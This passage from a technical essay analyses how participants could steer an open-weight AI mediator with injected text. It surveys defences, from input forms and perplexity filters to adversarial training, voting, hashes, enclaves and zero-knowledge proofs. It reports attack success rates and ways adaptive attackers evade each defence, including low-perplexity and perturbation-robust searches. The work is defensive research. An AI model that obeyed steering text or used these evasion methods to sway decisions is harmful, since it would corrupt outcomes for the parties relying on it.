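If steering text is easy to produce, the risk of detection may deter its use more than the effort required. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models authors who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. With a moderate chance of detection, only authors with low-quality papers try this, so a human referee can treat hidden instructions as evidence of low quality. Referees then review some papers themselves instead of leaving them all to AI, which can make the system work better than it would without manipulation. A mediator's operator might likewise treat steering text as a sign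 of a weak case. In a close dispute, however, a party with a reasonable claim could also be tempted to use it.

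## Making a published mediator harder to steer

An operator who publishes a mediator's weights can no longer rely on secrecy. The operator can still limit what participants submit, train the model to resist steering text, and change how the model turns reports into a recommendation. But attackers will know about these defences and can test their text on their own copy of the model before submitting it.

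### Replacing free text with fixed fields

The most reliable defence is to accept only answers to fixed questions instead of prose. If each side in a rent dispute answers ten yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 possible reports from each side and about a million possible pairs. The operator can run the model on every pair and correct any recommendation that makes no sense. Running every pair takes about four times as many evaluations as one standard run of greedy coordinate gradient.

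Participants then have nowhere to enter text that steers the mediator. They can still lie, and they can use the weights to work out which lie benefits them most. The operator therefore has to either check facts or certify regret, the most a participant could gain by lying, as designers of small auctions have done.

Limiting participants to a form can keep honest ones from explaining their circumstances. A form may ask whether the tenant paid late but not whether the bank had frozen the tenant's account by mistake. A box for "other circumstances" would let the tenant explain this, but attackers could also use it to steer the mediator.

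As a compromise, a second model could read each side's prose and fill in the form, much as one layer of Gudiño-Rosero's defence for consensus statements does. Attackers could steer the second model, but only into producing a form that an honest person in other circumstances might have submitted. Steering text would then achieve no more than a plausible lie, and the other side could read the form and dispute a wrong entry.

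### Filtering improbable text

Early searches produced gibberish, which is easy to detect because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that rejects text whose perplexity is too high. In tests with five small models, a version that checked ten tokens at a time caught every suffix that greedy coordinate gradient produced.

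The filter also rejected about 9% of harmless prompts on average, and 16% with one model. In mediation, false alarms would probably be most common for people who write in a second language or quote serial numbers and addresses. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious text to another defence instead of discarding it. For example, another model could paraphrase it, or the operator could ask the participant to rewrite it.

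An attacker who has the weights can search for text that also has low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, giving perplexity a weight of 10% in the attacker's objective, only about a fifth of the attacks passed the ten-token filter, and the attacks were barely more effective than no attack. Cutting the attack text from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the filter from 17% to 32%.

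Later searches were even better at evading perplexity filters. The success rate of Shi and colleagues' attack on judges fell by only one percentage point when the search also accounted for perplexity. These filters also can't catch persuasive text that a person or a language model has written in normal prose.

### Training the model to treat reports as data

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the participants' reports as one sequence of tokens. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early payphones, which sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could make free calls by blowing a toy whistle that produced the right tone, until phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel.

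StruQ imitates separate channels for instructions and data by marking the boundary between them with special tokens, which it removes from anything a user submits. It also trains the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data, using examples that contain them. On Llama, this cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to below 2%, but greedy coordinate gradient still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. The model processes both channels with the same weights, so the separation depends on what it has learned.

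Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train the model to prefer one response over another. Let *x* be a prompt with an instruction planted in the data, *y*₊ the response that follows the operator's instructions, and *y*₋ the response that follows the planted one. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

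Here π_θ gives probabilities under the model being trained, π₀ gives them under the original model, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. The loss falls as *y*₊ becomes more likely and *y*₋ less likely.

An earlier version always planted the instruction at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even a legitimate one, and completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools. Planting about half of the instructions at the beginning raised this to 84.5%. A mediator with the same fault might ignore a reasonable request only because it came at the end of the last statement.

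The improved method lowered scores by at most 2.7 percentage points on eight tests of ordinary ability. It also helped the model handle text that contains commands, which matters because parties to a dispute make many demands. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, a 70-billion-weight model did so correctly 79% of the time, up from 20% before the training. But the greedy coordinate gradient attack still succeeded against this model 47% of the time, down from 98%.

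In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. They also found gradient methods less reliable than other search methods.

#### Attacks that aim for a similar answer

*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) traces part of the weakness to the training examples. The instructions planted in Meta-SecAlign's examples usually lead to unrelated answers, such as "98" to a true-or-false question. But an attacker in mediation wants an answer much closer to the right one, such as "Party B goes first" instead of "Party A goes first".

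LocalAlign uses a language model to write planted instructions whose answers are wrong but similar to the correct one, and gives the most similar examples more weight in training. In a test with questions about long documents, handwritten attacks succeeded 7% of the time against LocalAlign, compared with 45% against Meta-SecAlign. When the questions required combining several documents, as a mediator has to combine several reports, attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 23% of the time.

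The training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of following detailed instructions from 80% to 74%, although most of this drop came from an initial stage that used Meta-SecAlign.

The two papers also report different results for how well Meta-SecAlign resists an attacker who has the weights. On the same base model and test collection, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 20.7% for greedy coordinate gradient, while Gong and colleagues report 2.4% for a version adapted to the defence. The difference may come from details of the training or the search. An operator should probably plan for the higher figure, since a participant can use whichever search works best.

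#### Training against stronger attacks

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the formula above. Because π₀ reads the prompt with the planted instruction, training keeps the new model close to a model that the instruction has already steered. SecPO instead gives π₀ the prompt without that instruction, so training concentrates on the examples where the instruction made the most difference.

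Suppose there are two possible recommendations, and a planted instruction raises the original model's probability of giving the wrong one from 1% to 90%. If β is 0.1, the first training step on this example is about a third larger under SecPO. If the instruction doesn't affect the original model, the step is the same size under both formulas.

SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, another language model tries up to 240 versions of the planted instruction against the model in training, and SecPO keeps the most effective one. In a test on 80 AgentDojo cases, attackers with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of cases against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign on the same model. Performance on nine tests of ordinary ability hardly changed.

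In another test, the planted instructions were about the same subject as the real task, such as a request for a false diagnosis while the model was diagnosing a patient. These attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time, although nobody had adapted them to SecPO. In Chicken, driver 2 would rather have no mediator once an attack works more than about 11% of the time.

The main tests of SecPO assumed that attackers couldn't see the weights. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded 5.8% of the time and an attack that used only the model's embeddings succeeded 10.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover one small model. In the AgentDojo test, SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still far less than most disputes are worth.

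*SecOPD* (2026) extends this kind of training to reasoning models. It scores every token the model writes, including those in its reasoning, by how likely the original model would be to write that token after reading the clean prompt. When Chen and colleagues tested it on difficult agent tasks, attacks succeeded 48% of the time with the defence and 52% without it. Retraining with SecPO's stronger examples lowered the success rate to 16%.

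#### What this training can't teach

These methods teach a model to ignore instructions in the data, but a mediator still has to take account of the information in the reports. Many of the 147 successful attacks examined in the SecPO paper presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's own task. The paper expects some future attackers to supply false information without any instruction. In mediation this would be an ordinary lie, and training a model to ignore instructions would not teach it to reject one. As with KataGo, participants can also keep looking for new attacks after training has ended.

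### Voting over altered copies

Text found by a token-by-token search often stops working if a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this against jailbreaks. It runs the model on several copies of a prompt, each with some characters randomly altered, and gives a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. A mediator could similarly give the recommendation that the majority of altered copies produce.

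Suppose a report has *m* words, of which *s* are steering text, and the operator replaces *M* random words in each copy. If the steering text fails whenever at least *k* of its words change, the probability that it fails on a single copy is

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,s)} \binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i} \Big/ \binom{m}{M}.$$

With an odd number of copies *N*, the probability that it fails on most of them is

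$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If a 20-word report contains five words of steering text and the operator replaces four words in each copy, α is 0.72, assuming that changing any one of the five words defeats the attack. A vote over five copies then resists the attack 86% of the time, and a vote over 11 copies resists it 94% of the time.

This guarantee depends on the text being fragile. If the attack fails only when at least two of its words change, α drops to 0.25, and the vote over 11 copies resists it 3% of the time. Voting makes the more likely result on a single copy even more likely, so it helps an attack that usually survives the changes. An attacker can look for text that survives them by averaging the loss over many randomly altered copies. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted versions of greedy coordinate gradient adapted to it,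 but persuasive prose is likely to survive a few changed words better than the gibberish that method produces.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the original assumption rarely holds. The success rate of attacks on Llama-2 fell gradually as they changed more characters, rather than dropping to zero at some value of *k*. They therefore assume only that the text still works with probability at most ε after *k* or more changes, which multiplies the guaranteed value of α by 1 − ε. In the first example, an ε of 0.1 lowers the guarantee for 11 copies from 94% to 85%. They also assume that attackers don't know the random changes, so the operator would have to keep these secret until everyone has submitted a report.

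*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) describes a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attack works. It holds if the correct answer would still have more than half of the votes after losing one for every copy that shows a changed word. Suppose each copy shows four randomly chosen words out of 20. Any one word appears in a fifth of the copies, so if more than 70% of copies give the right recommendation, changing one word can't reverse the majority. Protection against any two changed words requires about 87%, and protection against three is impossible.

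That guarantee applies when an altered text can be compared with an original, but a participant in mediation writes the whole report, so there is no original. It would be more useful for shared documents, such as a contract in which one side might have changed a few words.

Voting has drawbacks for honest participants. Running 11 copies takes 11 times as much computing as running one, and a random change to a copy can turn a rent of $800 into $300 or delete the word "not". Robey and colleagues found a small but real loss of ordinary performance. A majority vote would also remove randomness that the mediator needs. In Chicken, the operator would have to use the vote to set the odds and then make the random draw separately.

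### Combining different models

In Hofer and colleagues' tests, manipulative text built using one small model rarely worked on other companies' models. An operator could therefore run several different models and combine their recommendations. If the recommendation is an amount of money, taking the median gives good protection. Suppose five models output $400, $420, $450, $470 and $500 as the amount of a deposit a landlord should return, and the tenant steers the first one to $1,000. The average rises from $448 to $568, but the median rises only from $450 to $470. The tenant would have to steer at least three of the models to push the median above $500.

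When the models choose between two parties, the operator can use a majority vote. If an attack works on each of three models independently with probability *p*, it wins the vote with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

This is 10% when *p* is 20%, but 65% when *p* is 60%.

Publishing all the weights undermines the assumption of independence, because an attacker can search for text that works on every model. Zou and colleagues built suffixes using two models at once, and Jain and colleagues put the number of evaluations this takes at 513,000, about twice as many as for one model. It may still be hard to find a text that steers five very different models. Honest participants would also need to run all five to predict the recommendation, which makes publication less useful to them.

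An operator can also combine different kinds of defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested three defences on two open models, one of which protected both the input and the output. This layered defence had the lowest attack success rate on both models, and not because it refused more requests. The attacker succeeded an average of 221 times against each defence, compared with 366 times against the undefended models. But the attacker had only ten attempts at each harmful request, far fewer than a participant with the weights would have.

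### Rerunning the mediator without a suspicious passage

Publishing the weights also helps participants expose steering text. Suppose a mediator sends driver 1 first, and driver 2 notices an odd sentence in driver 1's statement. Driver 2 can rerun the mediator without the sentence and compare driver 1's chance of going first. If it falls from 91% to 52%, the sentence had a large effect.

This doesn't prove manipulation, because removing a sentence about a medical emergency could have the same effect. A better test is to replace the suspicious sentence with a plain paraphrase. The content probably mattered if driver 1's chance stays near 91%, while a fall to 52% suggests that the exact wording probably did.

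Participants could abuse this test. Almost any edit might reverse a recommendation that the model gave with a probability of 51%, and a losing party could use the weights to find a harmless deletion that does. The operator should therefore set the procedure in advance, for example by requiring the probability to change by at least 20 percentage points. Attackers could also prepare for the test by including two passages that each work alone, so that removing either one changes nothing. To rule this out in a report of 20 sentences, an auditor would have to try removing all 190 pairs of sentences.

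The rerun has to use the same reports, prompt, model version and settings as the original. It also has to produce the same output, which can be difficult even at temperature zero because different chips and software round numbers differently. If the operator drew a recommendation at random, participants need the seed to reproduce it, but the operator can't release the seed until everyone has acted.

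Sharing the reports conflicts with confidentiality. In Myerson's trading example, a seller who can see the buyer's report before making his own has more to gain from lying. The operator could avoid this by releasing the reports after the trade, but a seller who had admitted that the object was worth nothing to him might regret it the next time he traded with that buyer. People might also leave out an illness or a debt if they knew the other side would eventually read about it. Releasing only the suspicious passage isn't enough, because its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. The operator could run the test privately, but participants would then have to trust the result.

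### Penalties for steering text

Rerunning the mediator could make smaller penalties effective. In the earlier Chicken example, the penalty had to be more than 8 points because the operator caught only one attempt in ten. If reruns raised the detection rate to one in two, a penalty above 1.6 points would be enough.

A flag from a perplexity filter would not by itself justify penalizing a participant. Suppose ten out of 1,000 reports contain steering text and the filter catches all ten. If it also flags 9% of the honest reports, or 89 of them, about nine out of ten flagged participants will be innocent.

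If the participants are AI agents, the operator also has to stop them from copying one another's steering text. An agent that sees another's text succeed can put similar text in its own next report with almost no effort.

The operator should do more than discard steering text and continue as normal. Otherwise an attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt, so agents that see it may still try it themselves. A penalty that leaves attackers worse off than if they had been honest would give these agents a reason not to. Publishing the evidence from a rerun could give other participants steering text that works. The operator could announce the penalty and withhold the text, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the accusation was fair.

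## Letting participants check a mediator without giving them its gradients

A participant can predict what a mediator will recommend by running it or having someone else run it, but needs the weights to compute its gradients. An operator can therefore let participants test a mediator, or check afterwards which model advised them, without handing over the weights beforehand. This removes only part of the danger, because random searches and language models that rewrite their own drafts need only the mediator's outputs. Hiding the weights but allowing unlimited private trials would give little protection.

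### A metered public copy

The operator could offer a public copy of the mediator that answers a limited number of test cases for each participant. A fairly low limit is enough for some honest purposes. In Chicken, a driver who hears "yield" should obey if the other driver hears "go" in at least a third of such cases. If the copy shows both drivers' advice in 150 test draws, the driver hears "yield" in about 100 of them, and the other driver hears "go" in about 50 of those, give or take five. The driver would expect only about 33 if the true share were a third.

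The same limit would allow participants to test about 100 drafts of steering text, enough for one run of the rewriting attack that needs only queries. The operator could make this harder by accepting test cases only as answers on a form and then writing the prose version itself. Participants would then learn which facts matter but couldn't test their own wording. They could still pool the mediator's responses to train an imitation of it and compute gradients on that, though the resulting text might not work on the real mediator.

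Participants also have to trust that the copy is the same model as the mediator. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one on everybody else. Another motive is saving money, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could do this unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or cutting the time a model spends reasoning.

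### Publishing a hash first and the weights later

A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. An operator can therefore publish a hash to commit to a model without revealing it. In a dispute over a rent deposit, this could work as follows:

1. On Monday, the operator publishes one hash of a package that contains the weights, prompt, code, settings and random seed, along with a secret random number.
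2. By Wednesday, the landlord and the tenant submit their reports, which they can't change afterwards.
3. On Thursday, the mediator runs and recommends that the landlord return $450.
4. On Friday, after both sides have accepted or refused, the operator releases the package. Each side checks its hash against Monday's and reruns the model on the two reports.

The secret number stops participants from guessing the contents. Without it, a tenant who suspected the operator of using an unmodified public model could hash likely packages until one matched.

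If the hashes match and the rerun gives $450, the released model produced the recommendation, and the operator chose that model before reading either report. The operator also couldn't have tried several seeds on Thursday and kept the one that favoured the landlord. This depends on the operator publishing only one hash, since an operator that published ten could run ten models and reveal whichever gave the result it wanted.

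Small rounding differences may keep the rerun from matching exactly, and one changed token changes every later one (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). Song notes that approximate checks work well for someone who has the weights, the full text and the seed. The released package and the two reports supply all three, if each side is allowed to see what the other wrote.

On Monday, the hash reveals nothing about how the model treats tenants, so both sides have to decide whether to take part without being able to predict the result. The drivers in Chicken have the same problem. Suppose the operator states that each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3, but a driver suspects that the mediator really draws (yield, yield) eight times in ten and each of the others once in ten. A driver who hears "yield" should obey only if, before hearing it, they were at least 64% sure that the statement was true. The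 hash can make them more confident, because the later release would expose a lie, but they can't use it to calculate the mediator's actual probabilities.

Steering text is hard to prepare for the first session because nobody outside the operator has the mediator's weights yet. Participants can still write it by hand or develop it using another model. If the operator uses the same mediator the following week, everyone will have a copy of the weights and can develop steering text directly on it.

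The operator could collect a month's disputes, lock the reports, and release the weights only after settling every case. Or it could use a new model for each batch. But if the new model is similar to the old one, text written to steer the old one may still work, and if it isn't, honest participants can learn little from the old weights about what to expect.

### What a release can't undo

An operator can delay releasing a mediator's weights but can't take them back afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because no one can reliably stop people from using and sharing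 existing copies.

A mediator's operator is in a slightly better position because only the operator's copy of the model gives recommendations that count. If someone finds text that steers the model, the operator can retire it. But attackers can keep the old weights and use them to prepare attacks on the replacement.

Retiring the model also removes the predictability it was published to provide. Suppose two companies ran 500 invented cases through a mediator before agreeing in a contract to use it. If the operator replaces the model, they can no longer use those results to predict how the mediator will behave. If the contract specifies the old model's hash, they have to renegotiate or keep a mediator that one of them may know how to steer. The company that has found the steering text has little reason to agree to a change.

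Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recommend research on staged release, in which developers give partial access before publishing the weights. For a mediator, the first stage could be a metered copy. If someone found an attack at that stage, the operator would have to withdraw the model, but attackers wouldn't have its weights.

### Secure hardware with attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it has loaded. To check an attestation, a participant verifies that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the program's hash matches the expected hash, and that the statement includes a random number the participant has just supplied. Without the random number, the operator could replay an old attestation.

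*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model in such an environment as a trusted third party. The participants agree on the model, the prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each enters a whole number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second" and must keep no memory of what it has read.

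A language model in an enclave could similarly read two companies' confidential negotiating positions and answer only "deal possible" or "no deal". Such short answers reveal little if each side has one attempt, but a buyer who can keep trying can find a seller's lowest price among 1,024 possible prices in ten attempts, by halving the range each time. Attestation also doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In Myerson's trading example, the seller would still gain $15 by lying to a mediator in an enclave.

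Shumailov and colleagues describe the same conflict over publishing weights. They write that secure hardware in practice restricts participants to open models, because a full check requires access to everything the enclave runs. A matching hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the hashed model does. But they warn that open models let attackers construct adversarial inputs efficiently offline.

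One way around this is to let someone else examine the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency keeps the weights and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write for the model. For each application, the system produces a signed record with these parts:

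- a hash of the file the applicant submitted
- a hash of the cleaned text that the model read
- a hash identifying the model and scoring rules
- the time and the model's assessment

An independent auditor or appeals board can check that the agency used the approved model on the right application and didn't alter the result. The system also removes hidden material, such as comments and invisible characters, from each application and records anything suspicious. This stops some crude attacks, but persuasive or instruction-like text in the visible part can still reach the model. Bicakci treats prompt injection as an open problem.

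Participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the model. Song points out that they also depend on the chip's firmware and its resistance to side channels, which leak data through signals such as timing or power use. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips didn't keep data in memory confidential the way secure processors do, so operators had to isolate the machines physically and switch them off between uses. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that already runs language models in enclaves and publishes which models and system prompts it has approved.

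Attestation also can't make up for a poor model. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to check whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs followed a simple rule. It was right only 35% of the time, and an enclave would have attested to its wrong answers too.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The operator can publish a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each recommendation. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced that recommendation. Participants then don't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

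Many of these systems use a method called sumcheck, because neural networks mostly compute sums of products. Suppose the operator claims that 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator adds the two cases of *y* together and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The participant checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
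2. The participant picks a random value for *x*, such as 4, where 5*x* + 3 is 23. The operator sends the original expression with *x* = 4, which is 7*y* + 8. The participant checks that its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
3. The participant picks a random value for *y*, such as 10, and checks that the original expression at *x* = 4 and *y* = 10 equals 7 × 10 + 8 = 78.

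An operator who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the random value of *x* almost certainly leaves the operator with another false claim, which the last check exposes. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime. Checking a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, but the operator has to work through all the terms. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the operator also has to account for every intermediate value in the network, which makes proofs far slower to produce than to check.

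The time these systems take has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites one that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. The table gives figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg for three other systems, which used different chips.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 0.39 s | Yes |
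| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 0.023 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s | Yes |

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* concluded that such proofs still needed research before commercial use, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. That may be right for a chatbot with millions of users, but a mediator handles few cases and each one matters more. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, but negligible in a dispute over a deposit.

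Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak closed weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, hides the weights but doesn't check random sampling, and by default each proof covers a single token. FlashProve could work for a mediator that answers "A" or "B" by choosing the more probable token. It wouldn't be enough for Chicken, where the operator would have to prove that the random draw was fair without revealing the other driver's advice.

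Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the operator has to use this version in the real session. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so tests on the original may not predict the outcome of a close case.

Song's *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project, avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the output tokens. It is meant to catch a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output. But in mediation, changing one token can change which winner is named. Anchuri and colleagues' sampling method takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it is designed to catch models that behave very differently, and it reveals some information about the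 model.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that even a complete proof shows only that some committed weights produced the output, and those weights may not belong to the model participants have in mind. The operator could also produce a valid proof if steering text had changed the recommendation, because the model did give that recommendation.

### An independent auditor

If the operator gives the weights only to an auditor, the auditor can test what the committed model does by swapping the parties' names, searching for lies that would benefit a party, and using gradients to look for text that steers it. Defenders then have more access than attackers, and the operator can fix a weakness before participants discover it. If the operator publishes the weights, attackers have the same access as the operator and can search for as long as they like.

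Participants have to trust both the auditor's skill and honesty. A weak search can greatly understate regret, as You and colleagues found with auctions, so an auditor who searches badly could approve a mediator that is easy to exploit. An auditor might also sell the weights, or a thief might copy them, and either would be as irreversible as releasing them.

Sun and colleagues describe a similar danger among AI agents that don't want to reveal their parameters and ask an intermediary to vouch for them. The intermediary can take bribes to misreport the parameters at no risk, because no single agent has the evidence to prove the lie. To make a false report easier to expose, each side in a dispute could appoint its own auditor, and the auditors could compare hashes to confirm that they had received the same model.

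An auditor doesn't need the weights for some tests. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Xia and colleagues describe proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. This took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token test on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. An auditor might use such proofs to test for bias, but couldn't compute gradients from them, and so could miss attacks that need the weights.

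### A public base model with a private adapter

An operator can publish a base model and keep a small fine-tuned part, called an adapter, private. Participants can run the base model to roughly predict what the mediator will do. They can also use it to search for steering text, so the protection depends on how well that text works on the fine-tuned version.

*Snare* largely stopped suffixes built on the base model from working, using low-rank adapters no more than about 0.1% of each model's size. But the researchers had trained these adapters specifically to disrupt searches for suffixes. The measured success rate of zero also excluded successful attacks that contained telltale tokens, which the training had made the search likely to select. When the researchers ran the same type of attack on the adapted models, it still produced harmful answers 30% of the time, all traceable by those tokens.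 A simpler adapter, trained only to refuse harmful requests, roughly halved the success of another attack on two models and had no effect on the third.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to protect much less. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built jailbreaks on eight base models and tried them on fine-tuned versions they hadn't queried. Jailbreaks made with greedy coordinate gradient succeeded 9–40% of the time, compared with 30–70% for attackers who had the fine-tuned weights. A stronger attack designed for this situation succeeded 66–85% of the time against models with ordinary low-rank adapters.

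These experiments measured jailbreaking. Steering text might transfer less well if the adapter teaches the model how to weigh the two sides' claims, but then the base model would also predict the mediator's recommendations poorly. An operator therefore can't assume that an adapter will block attacks while leaving honest predictions accurate. Participants also can't verify the adapter unless the operator provides a hash, an attestation or a proof.

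### Comparing and combining the arrangements

The table treats each arrangement on its own. Plausible lies remain possible in every row unless the mediator's rule makes them unprofitable.

| Arrangement | What participants can verify | Whom they must trust | Steering attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open weights | How the published model treats any case, given the prompt and settings | The operator, to run the published model | All, including gradient searches and unlimited private trials |
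| Public base, private adapter | How the base model behaves | The operator, for the adapter | Text built on the base model, which often transfers |
| Hash, then release | Afterwards, which model ran | The operator, for how the model will behave | Handwritten or transferred text at first; all attacks if the operator reuses the model |
| Metered copy | Answers to a limited number of test cases | The operator, to use the same model in the real session | Handwritten or transferred text, and searches within the query limit |
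| Secure hardware | Which program is running | The chip manufacturer, and whoever examined the model | Handwritten or transferred text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model produced the output | Whoever examined the committed model | Handwritten or transferred text |
| Independent auditor | Only what the auditor reports | The auditor, and the operator to run the audited model | Handwritten or transferred text that the auditor missed |
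| Fully closed weights | Nothing | The operator | Handwritten or transferred text, and searches if the operator allows queries |

Several of these arrangements work better together. An auditor could examine the weights and publish their hash, and secure hardware could attest that each session used the model with that hash. A metered copy in the same hardware could answer participants' test cases, so they would know they were testing the real mediator.

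This combination would also help settle accusations of steering. If driver 2 suspects a sentence in driver 1's statement, the hardware could run the paraphrase test privately and report only how much driver 1's chance of going first changed. Driver 2 wouldn't need the weights or the rest of the statement, and wouldn't have to take the operator's word for the result.
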